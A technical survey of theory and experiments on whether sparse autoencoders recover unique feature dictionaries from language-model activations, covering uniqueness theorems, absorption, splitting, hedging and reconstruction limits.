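Far fewer samples are needed when the dictionary has no more columns than the space has dimensions. In 2012, Daniel Spielman, Huan Wang and John Wright studied square, invertible dictionaries with random codes. If the data form a matrix with one column per token, each latent's values across the tokens are a weighted sum of the matrix's rows, because D is invertible. These are the sparsest such sums. Their algorithm searches for them and recovers both the dictionary and the codes in polynomial time. According to Cohen and Gillis, results of this kind need roughly m log m samples when k is at most of order √m. The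 method doesn't carry over to superposition, where m > n, because weighted sums of n rows can't produce m linearly independent rows.

Cohen and Gillis themselves assume nothing random. For m ≤ n they need on the order of

$$\frac{m^3}{(m-k)^2}$$

samples, well spread over the subspaces that leave out one column each. With m = 768 and k = 40 this is about 850, up to a constant, where the older theorems ask for more than 10⁶⁸. They leave overcomplete dictionaries, noise and nonnegative codes to future work. For overcomplete dictionaries, Sanjeev Arora and others have found algorithms that provably succeed with polynomially many samples, but these again assume random codes. The astronomical counts therefore come from guarding against every possible coincidence, and may say little about how much data an SAE needs in practice.

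All these uniqueness theorems assume that the true dictionary reproduces every activation exactly. Charles Garfinkle and Christopher Hillar extended the theory to noisy signals in 2019. With noise, the best possible guarantee is stability, meaning that if the noise is small enough, any other dictionary that fits about as well must have columns close to the true ones.

### Features that always occur together

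The requirement that every support occur looks like a technicality, but some of it is unavoidable. Suppose feature 1 is "Python code", with direction $d_1 = (1, 0)$, and feature 2 is "program code", with direction $d_2 = (0, 1)$. Feature 1 never occurs without feature 2. Now replace $d_1$ by $(0.8, -0.6)$ and keep $d_2$. An activation with strengths $z_1$ and $z_2$ has an exact code in the new dictionary:

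$$z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 = 1.25\,z_1\,(0.8, -0.6) + (z_2 + 0.75\,z_1)\,d_2.$$

Both new values are nonnegative. On Python text, both latents are active in either dictionary, and on text in other languages, only the latent for $d_2$ is. The two dictionaries therefore give the same reconstructions with the same supports on every token, so more data of this kind can't distinguish them. A single token with only feature 1 active could, because for the activation (3, 0) the original dictionary needs one latent and the rival needs two, with values 3.75 and 2.25.

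Peng and colleagues give the general form of this swap, which subtracts any multiple of the broader feature's direction from the narrower one's. They point out that each new latent is active on exactly the same inputs as before. The data therefore determine when "Python code" is present but not its direction, which matters to anyone who wants to add or remove that direction in the network.

The problem is worse if the two features also keep a fixed ratio. If $z_1 = z_2$ on every token, for example, a single latent along the diagonal can replace both without changing the reconstruction, and a method that optimizes for the sparsest codes will learn that latent instead of the two separate features.

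### Rival dictionaries of a different size

Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so a theorem that compares a dictionary D of m columns only with rivals of the same size leaves out some alternatives. The uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues also covers smaller rivals. It assumes that activations equal Dz exactly, that the codes z are nonnegative with at most k active features, and that D satisfies the lower half of the restricted isometry property (RIP) for codes with up to 2k active features. A rival with m′ columns and at most k′ active latents must satisfy the corresponding condition for codes with up to 2k′ active latents.

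The theorem also requires that, for every choice of k features, the codes using only those features do not all fit inside a finite collection of subspaces of dimension less than k. A finite dataset never meets this condition when k is at least 2, because each code lies on a line through the origin and finitely many such lines cover the whole dataset. The condition therefore describes an idealised, infinite set of inputs.

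Under these assumptions, a rival dictionary that reproduces every activation exactly can't have k′ < k. If it has the same m and k, it is the true dictionary with its columns reordered. If it has fewer than m columns, it must use at least 2k latents on some input. The three directions in the plane from the earlier examples show this last case for k = 1. If each activation is a multiple of $d_1$, $d_2$ or $d_3$, then a dictionary without $d_3$ still reproduces every activation, but it needs two active latents for $5d_3$, which equals $3d_1 + 4d_2$.

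Richness implies that the span of any k true directions lies inside the span of a single rival support, because finitely many lower-dimensional subspaces can't cover it. Comparing dimensions gives k′ ≥ k. If k′ = k, the two spans are equal, and intersecting two such spans that share exactly one feature leaves only that feature's direction.

For smaller rivals, the proof turns to matching. Each true direction is a sparse sum of rival columns, so draw a link from it to every column in that sum. Two facts follow:

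- Any set of up to 2k true directions links to at least as many rival columns as it has members, because the true directions are linearly independent.
- Any set of up to k true directions links to at most k′ rival columns, because they all fit inside one rival support.

By Hall's marriage theorem, every true direction can have its own rival column, which would give m′ ≥ m, if every set of true directions links to at least as many columns as it has members. Suppose k′ < 2k and some set breaks this rule, and take the smallest such set. It has more than 2k members and exactly one column too few. If we set one member aside, each of the others can have its own column. Starting from the member set aside, we connect the members one at a time into a tree, where each new edge stands for a different column linked to both of its ends. Take a subtree with 2k edges. Its 2k + 1 members divide into two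 sides, with every edge running between them. The smaller side has at most k members but touches all 2k edges, so it links to at least 2k columns, which contradicts the limit of k′.

A companion theorem shows how quickly the cost rises. For almost every choice of true directions, a smaller exact rival with more than n columns needs

$$k' \ge 1 + (n-1)\,\frac{m-m'}{m}.$$

With n = 768, a dictionary with 10% fewer columns needs at least 78 active latents on some input, and one with 20% fewer needs at least 155. Peng and colleagues have published proofs of their theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step.

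These results don't rule out larger dictionaries that are also exact. Adding a column that no code uses gives another exact dictionary with the same k, and less trivial additions may exist. This is a substantial gap because researchers choose the width of an SAE without knowing the number of features.

### Allowing features to split

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) uses a weaker definition of uniqueness to handle larger rival dictionaries. Its theorem allows a rival to split a feature into several directions, as long as the rival's columns fall into disjoint groups, one for each true feature, and some nonnegative combination of each group points almost exactly along that feature's direction. The true dictionary is then the smallest one available, and a rival of the same size must match it up to order and scale, with a small error in direction.

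The theorem doesn't assume random codes or a known number of features, and it covers m > n. It does assume exact reconstruction with nonnegative codes, and four further conditions:

- Each activation uses at most a fixed number of features, which doesn't grow with m.
- When a feature is active, its average strength isn't negligible.
- Among the tokens where a feature is active, the share that also contain any other particular feature is far below 1/√m.
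- The feature directions are nearly perpendicular.

These conditions make the matrix of codes approximately invertible, so each feature direction almost equals some weighted combination of the activations. The result is asymptotic and doesn't quantify the error for a particular model. It also applies only to alternative dictionaries that meet the same conditions, so it doesn't rule out one whose latents often occur together.

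The limit on co-occurrence is strict. For 4,096 features, 1/√m is about 1.6%. If 40 of them were active at random on each token, any feature would be active on about 1% of the tokens where another given feature is active, which is hardly "far below" the limit. Related features in real text occur together far more often than chance predicts, and a feature that occurs only alongside a broader one co-occurs with it 100% of the time.

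Chen and colleagues tested this limit in a simulation with 256 features in 48 dimensions, three of them active at a time. They trained an SAE with 2,048 latents using their own method, which adjusts each latent's bias to control how often it is active. The share of features it recovered fell sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√m, or about 6% here. This result is evidence about one training method and doesn't show that the dictionary stops being unique, because a unique dictionary can still be hard to learn.

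They also prove that a simplified version of the method finds every feature when the directions are random, the features are about equally common and the SAE is wide enough. For $m$ features, the proof requires at least about $m^{1.5}$ latents, or more than 260,000 for 4,096 features. Their simulations needed fewer when the latents could influence one another during training, an effect the proof leaves out. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, the full method gave more consistent latents across runs than TopK, but an L1 penalty gave even more consistent ones in three of four comparisons.

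Every theorem so far assumes that activations are sparse sums of feature directions. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) derives this structure from how a network learns. In its model, a few active variables out of many produce an input through an arbitrary invertible function that can be highly nonlinear. The labels depend on the variables only through a smaller set of linear measurements. If the network has enough dimensions for those measurements and training reaches the best possible classification loss, the part of the activation that affects the output is a *linear* function of the variables. This linear function has the same spark as the original measurements. When the spark exceeds 2k, sparse coding can in principle recover the variables.

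That result doesn't depend on nonnegativity, which matters in a separate theorem for networks with exactly as many neurons as variables. In that theorem, nonnegative activations and pressure to keep them small lead each neuron to represent one variable, so there is no superposition to undo. In simulations of the compressed case, dictionary learning without labels reached a correlation of about 0.86 with the true variables when one was active at a time, and did notably worse when more were active. With too few dimensions, the best encoder is generally nonlinear, and the sum of directions that an SAE is meant to recover may not exist. A real language model never reaches the best possible loss, so the theorem gives a reason to expect sparse sums in trained networks but can't prove they exist.

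### Stable dictionaries with unstable codes

Nelson and colleagues ask when two trained SAEs must agree with each other, leaving aside the true features. Their first construction shows why agreement on the dictionary isn't enough. The dictionary contains two pairs of directions: (1, 0) and (0, 1), and (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) scaled to length one. Either pair can produce any point in the plane. For instance, the activation (3, 3) is both 3(1, 0) + 3(0, 1) and 2(1, 0.5) + 2(0.5, 1).

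In their general version, k columns are perpendicular and all the others lie in the k-dimensional subspace they span, so nearly every reconstruction has more than one possible support. Such a dictionary has a very small spark, and nothing suggests that trained SAEs look like it.

To exclude such cases, they use an *approximate RIP* that researchers can check in practice. It drops the combinations of latents that never occur. For two inputs chosen at random, let S be the union of their supports. The RIP inequality, with constant δ, has to hold only for codes whose latents are all in S. Sets of latents that never appear together in such a union can be arbitrarily dependent.

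Even this leaves about 10¹⁷ pairs of training tokens, so Nelson and colleagues estimate it from one input at a time. They take the 2k latents with the largest encoder outputs before sparsification, a set that tends to include the active latents and the ones most easily confused with them. They then build a table of inner products between these latents' dictionary columns. Its eigenvalues would all be 1 if the columns were perpendicular, so they average the eigenvalues' squared deviations from 1. This average is quick enough to compute that it can serve as a penalty during training.

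The average can't be used to confirm the condition, because the theorem depends on the worst eigenvalue. One eigenvalue of zero among 80 would mean that the columns are linearly dependent, but it would add only 0.0125 to the average. Random directions in 768 dimensions average about 0.10. On Pythia-160M, the TopK dictionaries averaged 0.183. For SAEs that allow negative values, the penalty lowered the average from 0.183 to 0.114, close to the random level.

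Their main theorem takes two SAEs that both satisfy the approximate RIP with some δ < 1 and reconstruct every activation to within ε. It also makes two assumptions about the codes. For each latent there must be two observed supports that have only this latent in common. And the codes on each observed support must vary in all k dimensions, to a degree that a constant ζ measures. If ε is small enough, the latents of the two SAEs match one to one, with signs $s_i = \pm 1$, and

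$$\|d_i - s_i\, d'_{\pi(i)}\| \le 2\left(1 + \frac{2}{\alpha}\right)\frac{2\sqrt{k}}{\zeta\sqrt{1-\delta}}\;\varepsilon, \qquad \alpha = \sqrt{1 - \left(\frac{2\delta}{1+\delta}\right)^2},$$

where π(i) is the partner of latent i in the other SAE. A similar bound holds for the codes. Both go to zero with ε.

The proof again matches subspaces. The columns in one support span a k-dimensional subspace of activation space. If k sufficiently varied activations in that subspace also share a support in the other SAE, then low reconstruction error forces the two supports' subspaces to lie close together. The approximate RIP keeps the subspaces of different supports well apart. So if two supports of the first SAE overlap only in latent i, their matching supports in the second SAE must also overlap in exactly one latent, which the proof matches to i.

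After the paper's acceptance, Nelson and colleagues found a gap in the proof while formalising it in Lean with help from the AI model GPT-6 Astra. They had assumed that each support has a varied batch of k activations, but the proof requires a batch that also shares a support in the second SAE. To guarantee such a batch even when the second SAE divides the activations among its own supports, they added the assumption that the codes on each support fill some region of k-dimensional space with positive density. Lean has checked the central argument and its bounds, but the step from the density assumption to a varied batch is still proved only on paper.

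The theorem promises only run-to-run identifiability, and only on the distribution that both SAEs trained on.

### Stability in synthetic and real activations

The experiment makes three cumulative changes to a TopK SAE. The first is AbsTopK, which keeps the k values with the largest absolute value, so latents can be negative. The second adds the approximate RIP penalty. The third replaces the single-pass encoder with five correction steps in the style of Gregor and LeCun. The synthetic data matched the Pythia-160M setting in size and was generated from random directions without noise. Dictionary similarity is the mean absolute cosine between matched columns.

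| SAE | Synthetic: squared error | Synthetic: support overlap | Pythia-160M: squared error | Pythia-160M: support overlap | Pythia-160M: dictionary similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.113 | 0.166 | 0.398 | 0.813 |
| AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.177 | 0.631 | 0.873 |
| AbsTopK with penalty | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.179 | 0.526 | 0.858 |
| AbsTopK with penalty and multistep encoder | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.148 | 0.375 | 0.797 |

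On synthetic data, the multistep encoder raised the overlap from 0.49 to 0.997 and almost eliminated the error. TopK did poorly on this test partly because the true codes took both signs, and an SAE with nonnegative codes would need twice as many latents to represent them. In a harder synthetic test, where the true directions formed clusters, the multistep encoder reached an overlap of 0.87.

On Pythia-160M, the same encoder had the lowest error and the lowest stability of the four, with overlap falling from 0.53 to 0.38. The image model DINOv2 showed the same pattern, with overlap falling from 0.59 to 0.36. The penalty reduced the overlap of the SAEs' own codes on Pythia-160M but raised it on DINOv2. When orthogonal matching pursuit computed the codes on Pythia-160M, the penalty raised the overlap from 0.40 to 0.47, even though the dictionaries agreed slightly less. This fits the theory,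 in which the stability of codes depends on how distinct co-occurring columns are as well as on whether the columns recur.

Nelson and colleagues suspect that optimisation mainly causes the remaining instability, and that their SAEs may also be too small for the data. Optimisation can't fully explain instability in general, because the same encoder at the same size reached nearly the same solution on every synthetic run. The synthetic data had one exact sparse description, which these SAEs had enough latents to express. Pythia's activations may have no such description at this width and sparsity. A more flexible encoder would then have more ways to reach a good approximation, and different runs could settle on different ones. The experiment doesn't separate this explanation from harder optimisation on real data, but repeating it at several widths and values of k would help.

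Stability also made little difference when the researchers used the latents to detect known concepts in Pythia-160M. All four SAEs scored between 0.906 and 0.909.

### Do real activations meet the conditions?

The older theorems require every possible support to occur, which fails on any real text because many supports would combine features that no sentence contains together. Nelson and colleagues use a weaker condition, that each latent be the only overlap between two observed supports. This is more realistic, and researchers could check it on a trained SAE. Hierarchy can still violate it. If a "Python code" latent is active only when a "program code" latent is, any two supports that share the first also share the second. A single latent that is active on every token would violate the condition for all the others, because every pair of supports would share it.

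The assumption that codes vary enough within each support is harder to verify. The proof needs at least 40 different codes on each set of 40 latents, but there are so many possible sets that a particular one may occur only once in the training data. Nelson and colleagues argue that, in the limit of infinite data, only pathological data would violate the assumption, because k latents would have to describe something with fewer than k degrees of freedom. But such cases may be common, since a feature that is either off or on at a fixed strength adds a latent to the support without adding any variation.

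The correct m and k are also unknown for a real network, so results for fixed values apply only if the researcher happens to choose the right ones. The number of active features presumably varies from token to token. Nobody can measure the spark or RIP of the true directions without already having those directions. Measurements on a learned dictionary show only whether the SAE's own columns are distinct enough.

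Reconstruction is where the gap between theory and practice is easiest to quantify. The theorem of Nelson and colleagues requires

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{\zeta\,(1-\delta)\,\alpha}{8\sqrt{k}\,(\alpha+2)}$$

on every activation. Take the most favourable case, δ = 0, in which all the relevant columns are perpendicular. For k = 40, the limit is then 0.0066ζ. They scale activations to length one, so ζ can't exceed 1 here, and the residual may be at most 0.66% of an activation's length. Their best SAE on Pythia-160M has a mean squared error of 0.148, which corresponds to a typical residual of about 38%, almost 60 times the limit. With δ = 0.75, roughly the value for random directions, the limit falls to about 0.2%. The real limit is probably much lower still, because the only general lower bound on ζ in the repaired proof shrinks with the number of possible supports and is practically zero at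 this size.

More active latents would reduce the residual, but the limit also falls with √k, and it becomes harder for 2k columns to stay distinct. It isn't clear that the problem goes away in larger models. Vompa's SAEs explained 99.9% of the variance on Qwen3-4B, which still leaves a residual of roughly 3% of an activation's typical length.

A dictionary can miss the limit and still be right, since the theorem gives only a sufficient condition. The multistep SAE on synthetic data also missed the limit, with a typical residual of about 3%, yet its runs agreed almost perfectly. The synthetic AbsTopK SAEs left a squared error of 0.318, about twice that of any SAE on Pythia-160M, but their dictionaries still had a similarity of 0.935 between runs. Their error came mostly from the encoder, as the earlier comparison with orthogonal matching pursuit showed. A large residual can therefore coexist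 with an almost unique dictionary. On Pythia-160M, the same comparison favoured the encoder, so something else must explain at least part of the residual.

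## What the training objective rewards

Training can fail to recover the true dictionary, even a unique one, because a different dictionary can have a lower loss. This can happen even when every feature is sparse, the width is right and optimisation is perfect. The errors follow regular patterns, called absorption, splitting and hedging, and some of them also determine what ends up in the residual.

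### Absorption

Suppose feature 1 is "starts with S" and feature 2 is the word "short", so feature 2 never occurs without feature 1. Their directions $d_1$ and $d_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors, and each feature has strength 1 when active. The activation is then always 0, $d_1$ or $d_1 + d_2$. The ideal SAE has one latent for each direction, and both are active on "short".

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, prove that a different SAE has a lower loss. Add δ times $d_1$ to the second column and lower the first latent's value on "short" from 1 to 1 − δ. The reconstruction stays exact:

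$$(1-\delta)\,d_1 + (d_2 + \delta d_1) = d_1 + d_2.$$

A ReLU encoder can produce these values, because subtracting $\delta d_2$ from the first latent's encoder weights changes its value only on "short". If $p_{10}$ is the probability of feature 1 alone and $p_{11}$ the probability of both, the average L1 norm of the code is

$$p_{10} + (2-\delta)\,p_{11}.$$

With $p_{10} = 0.09$ and $p_{11} = 0.01$, the expected sparsity penalty falls from 0.11 at δ = 0 to 0.10 at δ = 1. At δ = 1, the "starts with S" latent is off on "short", and the "short" latent represents both directions.

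In the proof, the second column can grow longer than 1, which is not usually allowed for dictionary columns. If columns have length 1, the second latent needs the value $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, so the total sparsity penalty for "short" is $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. This still decreases steadily as δ goes from 0 to 1.

| Activation | Probability | Separate latents | Full absorption | Full absorption, columns of length one |
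|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $d_1$ | 0.09 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $d_1 + d_2$ | 0.01 | 2 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Average | | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.104 |

Normalising the columns removes about 40% of the saving but leaves the incentive in place.

Other ways of enforcing sparsity have the same problem. A penalty on the number of active latents also falls from 0.11 to 0.10, but only once absorption is complete. *C²R* (2026) states a lemma that both L1 and TopK favour splitting and absorption over the ideal solution when reconstruction is equally good. TopK has no sparsity penalty, so absorption helps by freeing one of the k places for another feature, and the two solutions score equally if there are already places to spare.

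The hierarchy doesn't have to be perfect either. Suppose the narrower feature sometimes occurs alone, with probability $p_{01}$. The tilted column fits those tokens less well, but the extra error grows only as δ², while the reduction in the sparsity penalty grows in proportion to δ. A small enough tilt therefore always lowers the total loss. For small λ, the best tilt is roughly $\delta = \lambda p_{11} / (2p_{01})$.

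Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect in a simulation with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and an SAE with four latents. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the SAE absorbed the broader one into the narrower one and still recovered the remaining two perfectly. Neither superposition nor a wrong number of latents can explain the failure, because the simulation had neither.

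They also traced a case in Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model. One latent in a published SAE seems to detect tokens that start with S, but it is inactive on the token "short", where a latent for that word is active instead. The "short" latent's direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction that a linear classifier uses to detect S, about a fifth of the first latent's. But the "short" latent is about five times as active, so it contributes a similar amount of the S direction. Setting it to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for S when the model was asked for the word's first letter. After the researchers removed the S direction from the latent, setting it to zero had no significant effect.

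*A is for Absorption* found absorption in every SAE it tested, including hundreds of published ones, and found it more often in wider and sparser SAEs. Its measure counts only cases where the main latents are completely off and a single other latent clearly dominates, so it probably underestimates how common absorption is.

### Which latents can coexist

Dorrell extends this reasoning to any two latents, i and j, in a dictionary that is optimal under an L1 penalty. The angle between their columns is θ. As before, moving a small amount ε of column i into column j and lowering latent i's value by $\varepsilon z_j$ reduces the L1 norm by $\varepsilon z_j$. This lengthens column j, and restoring its length raises the L1 norm by $\varepsilon z_j \cos\theta$. The net reduction per token averages $\varepsilon(1-\cos\theta)\,\bar z_j$, where $\bar z_j$ is the mean value of latent j.

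The complication is that latent j may be active while latent i is off, and the change would then make latent i negative. To avoid this, raise latent i on every token by ε times the largest such value of $z_j$, and let the offset b cancel the effect on the reconstruction. The change no longer pays if

$$(1-\cos\theta)\,\bar z_j \;\le\; \max\{z_j : z_i = 0\}.$$

If latent j is active only when latent i is, the right-hand side is zero, and the condition fails unless the two columns are identical. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain both a "dog" latent and a "labrador" latent that is active only when the "dog" latent is. A similar argument in the opposite direction gives a lower bound, which can fail only if the two latents are never off together.

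For more than two latents, each token where latent i is off gives one point, whose coordinates are the other latents' values divided by their means. To pass the test, the point with coordinates 1 − cos θ, one for each other latent, must lie in the convex hull of these points, meaning it must be a weighted average of them. A set of latents can fail this test even if every pair in it passes.

Absorption turns a hierarchy into mutually exclusive categories, such as "short" and "starts with S but isn't short". These categories pass the test easily. Independent features that are each often off also pass it easily, which is why SAEs can recover them.

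Dorrell checked 3,700 frequently active latents of an SAE trained on GPT-2 Small, and all of the roughly 14 million ordered pairs passed the pairwise test. But the test is lenient. If latent j is active on 1% of tokens, always at the same strength, that strength is 100 times its mean over all tokens, while 1 − cos θ never exceeds 2. A pair can therefore pass because of a single token on which the narrower latent is active and the broader one is off. The result fits the prediction that trained SAEs contain no strict hierarchies, but it can't show whether the network itself contains them.

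### Splitting and very wide dictionaries

Splitting replaces one latent of a narrow SAE with several more specific latents in a wider one. Chanin and colleagues found separate latents for tokens starting with uppercase L and lowercase l. They don't consider this kind of split a serious problem, since both latents are easy to identify. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a worse case, in which a punctuation latent splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks. No latent then represents punctuation in general, though that may be the category that affects the model's behaviour.

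Splitting can lower the loss even without a hierarchy. In a toy example from *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024), the data form two equally common Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions, centred on μ and −μ, where μ has length 2. The natural SAE has two latents, one pointing at each centre, but an SAE with 1,000 latents can reach a lower total loss.

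Nearly all the variation lies within the clusters. The direction of μ accounts for only 5 of the average squared length of 104, or about 5%, while the closest of 1,000 random directions to a given data point would typically account for about 10% of that point's squared length. More latents therefore help by fitting the noise around each centre, even though there are only two clusters.

Dorrell shows that when width is unlimited, the optimum has at most one active latent per token and a separate latent for every ray from the offset b that contains data. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the activation (3, 4) has a penalty of 7 with latents along $d_1$ and $d_2$, but 5 with a single latent in its own direction. A single latent also lowers the penalty for any other activation that uses two different directions, because the straight line is always shorter. Splitting therefore continues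 until the dictionary is a list of the distinct activation directions in the dataset.

The residual almost disappears in this limit. Adding a latent with value z along a residual r changes the loss by $-2z\|r\| + z^2 + \lambda z$. This can be negative only if $\|r\| > \lambda/2$, so no residual is longer than λ/2 at the wide optimum. For an L1-trained SAE, an error floor above λ/2 must come from limited width, the encoder or imperfect optimisation. An SAE can also reduce its error below that floor by memorising activations, so a smaller residual isn't evidence that it has found more features.

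The same analysis explains how SAEs can represent dense variables. If a one-dimensional variable is at its minimum on more than half of tokens, the optimum needs only one latent. If it is denser, the optimum uses two latents with opposite directions, one for values above the median and one for values below. Dorrell cites earlier work that found such pairs in SAEs on Gemma 2, with each latent active on 10% to 50% of tokens. A one-dimensional dense component therefore doesn't have to stay in the residual. A dense component that varies in many dimensions needs far more latents, because its values lie along many rays.

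### Hedging and the wrong number of active latents

Hedging happens when an SAE has too few latents, or too few active at once. Suppose the SAE in the "short" example had only one latent. Ignoring the penalty and the offset, the direction that minimises squared error is about $d_1 + 0.11\,d_2$, not $d_1$. Adding some of the narrower feature's direction lowers the average error from 0.0100 to 0.0089. Absorption instead adds the broader feature's direction to the narrower latent. The reconstruction term causes hedging, and the sparsity penalty causes absorption. More latents can reduce hedging but also make absorption easier.

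*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that too low an L0 causes similar mixing even when there are enough latents. If two perpendicular features of strength 1 are active but the SAE can use only one latent, it has to drop one of the features. Tilting the latent by ε towards the dropped feature lowers the squared error on that token by about 2ε. On tokens with only the first feature, the tilt adds only about ε². A small tilt therefore lowers the loss as long as the features sometimes occur together. The offset b can cover the average contribution of dropped features, so the remaining gain from tilting comes from how their presence varies with the other features.

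This explains the pattern in their simulations. They generated data from five perpendicular features, with two active on average, and made feature 0 tend to occur with each of the others. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. When they started another SAE at the correct solution but with an L0 of 1.8, training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for features 1 to 4 all gained a positive component of feature 0. When feature 0 instead tended not to occur with the others, those latents gained a negative component of it. They suggest that in an SAE trained on a language model, a latent for French poetry might contain a meaningless negative component of "Harry Potter".

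In a larger simulation with 50 features, 11 of them active on average, an SAE trained with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73. An SAE with the true directions and the same L0 had an error of 4.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the expected squared error. Researchers usually compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and at low L0 the correct SAE would look worse on such a plot than the wrong one.

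Setting L0 too high also mixed features, but many latents remained correct, whereas setting it too low affected every latent. An SAE that started training with too many active latents and moved down to 11 recovered the features, while one that started with too few kept many wrong latents.

One proposed way to find the right L0 is to measure the average absolute cosine between dictionary columns, since mixing makes columns overlap. In the simulations, this average was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma-2-2B, SAEs with the L0 chosen this way were also best at detecting known concepts from a few latents, and most commonly used SAEs had a lower L0. The argument is weaker for real networks because the simulated features were perpendicular. If related features in a network have overlapping directions, the dictionary with the least overlap may not be the correct one.

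### What can stay in the residual

When a whole dictionary is optimal under an L1 penalty, the residual's component along a latent's column is exactly λ/2 on every token where that latent is active, the same as the shrinkage of a single latent. Dorrell checked this on the GPT-2 Small SAE. The training penalty implied a median component of 2.32 in the units of the activations, and the median measured across latents was 2.38.

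His second condition concerns features that are missing from the dictionary. Suppose a missing feature adds s to the residual along a unit direction u, where s has mean zero and variance σ². For each latent d with column $w_d$, an optimal dictionary must satisfy

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\min_{z_d=0} s \;\le\; -\sigma^2\,(w_d\cdot u) \;\le\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\max_{z_d=0} s.$$

The middle term measures how much the reconstruction would improve if latent d took on some of the missing feature. The outer terms measure how much this change would add to the loss, since the latent has to stay nonnegative on tokens where it is now off. If the missing feature varies widely on those tokens, the added loss is large and the feature can remain in the residual. A larger λ widens the range between the outer terms and lets more structure stay in the residual.

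A sparse, meaningful feature can therefore be part of the residual at an optimum, so structure in the residual isn't necessarily dense. But the condition rules out leaving out "labrador" while keeping "dog". Labradors are never present when the "dog" latent is off, so s is constant on those tokens and the range shrinks to a single nonzero value. The "dog" latent therefore has to include some of the labrador direction, even if the dog and labrador directions are perpendicular. This is another case of hedging, and part of a missing feature can end up in a latent instead of the residual.

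### Data unlike the training set

An SAE is optimal, at best, for the data it was trained on, so Dorrell used both conditions to test whether the SAE's dictionary still fits other data. The GPT-2 Small SAE was trained on English web text. Pairs of latents passed on English Wikipedia, but some failed on French and German Wikipedia and on code. For example, a latent that responds to foreign words within English text was active so often on French Wikipedia that ordinary grammar latents were active only when it was. In Python code, a latent that responds to islands and beaches in English was active only when a latent for stray spaces was also active.

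The result for the residual condition was similar. Dorrell computed the smallest penalty at which the residuals would satisfy the condition and divided it by the penalty used in training, so a ratio above 1 is a violation. The ratio was 0.19 to 0.35 on English web text and Wikipedia in all three languages, and 1.0 to 1.9 on code. The violation on code was clear for a small SAE with 768 latents but only slight for the main SAE.

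He also applied the SAE, which had trained on layer 8 of the network, to other layers.

| Layer | FVU | Pairs that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.77 | 146 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 22 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 8 (training layer) | 0.14 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.38 | 3 |

The test misses moderate changes. At layers 7 and 9 the FVU was about twice its value at layer 8, yet no pair failed. At layer 10 the reconstruction was worse than always predicting the mean, but only three pairs failed. Unlike the FVU, the test identifies which latents have changed in activity, which matters to anyone who relies on a label written for the training data.

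### Low loss without the features

Reconstruction error measures mistakes in the activation, not in the code. If an SAE has the true dictionary $D$ but returns the code $\hat z$ instead of the true strengths $z$, its squared error is $\|D(z-\hat z)\|^2$, not $\|z-\hat z\|^2$, so mistakes in the code that cancel in the activation add nothing to the error.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) builds its analysis on this gap. Cui, Zhang and colleagues study an SAE with no offsets or sparsity penalty, whose decoder is the transpose of its encoder. They derive a closed-form optimum for overlapping feature directions that form opposite pairs or regular polygons. At this optimum, the decoder's columns are the true directions, and the SAE's code is $\sigma(D^{\top}Dz)$, in which overlapping features partly cancel.

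In the first example, three features have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the last two point in opposite directions. The code is (0.5, 0.2, 0), so the weakest feature appears to be the strongest. In the second, three features point 120 degrees apart and have strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The code is (0.3, 0, 0), so two of the features are missing from it.

Only part of this is due to the SAE. The first activation is identical to one with strengths 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so no method could recover the original values. In the second example, equal amounts of all three features cancel, so a solver for the sparsest exact nonnegative code would return (0.4, 0.2, 0). The SAE is responsible only for the difference between that code and (0.3, 0, 0).

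Features no longer shrink when they are so sparse that almost every nonzero activation contains only one feature. Cui and colleagues prove that the SAE then recovers the features exactly, provided that no two of their directions have a positive cosine. They also prove that this solution is unique if there are as many latents as features. The condition on directions is very restrictive because, as Dorrell notes, at most 2n directions in n dimensions can satisfy it, which is 1,536 for Pythia-160M.

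The theory is also limited by the lack of a sparsity penalty. In n dimensions, a ReLU SAE with 2n latents, two pointing in opposite directions along each axis, reconstructs all activations perfectly whatever the features are. For three feature directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, four such latents have zero loss but the closed-form solution does not, so it can't be optimal at every width the theorem covers.

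As a remedy, Cui and colleagues give less weight in the reconstruction loss to activation coordinates that mix many features. Since the features are unknown, they estimate mixing from variance, assuming that coordinates with higher variance mix fewer features. On Pythia-160M, a language model's descriptions of latents predicted their activity more accurately with this weighting, by an average of 3.8 percentage points across 12 layers. Better descriptions don't show that the latents match features. The weights also depend on the choice of axes, so rotating the activation space would change them without changing the features.

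Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) reach a more general negative result in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They too assume that features are extremely sparse, so the loss is approximately the sum of the errors from reconstructing each feature alone. This approximate loss is zero whenever the SAE can reconstruct every feature direction. An SAE with more latents than features can do this without learning any of the true directions. For example, four latents along (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) can reconstruct features along (1, 0) and (0, 1). This solution uses two latents for each feature, so a limit of one active latent would exclude it. SAEs on language models usually allow dozens of active latents, so they could learn such solutions if features are as sparse as the theory assumes.

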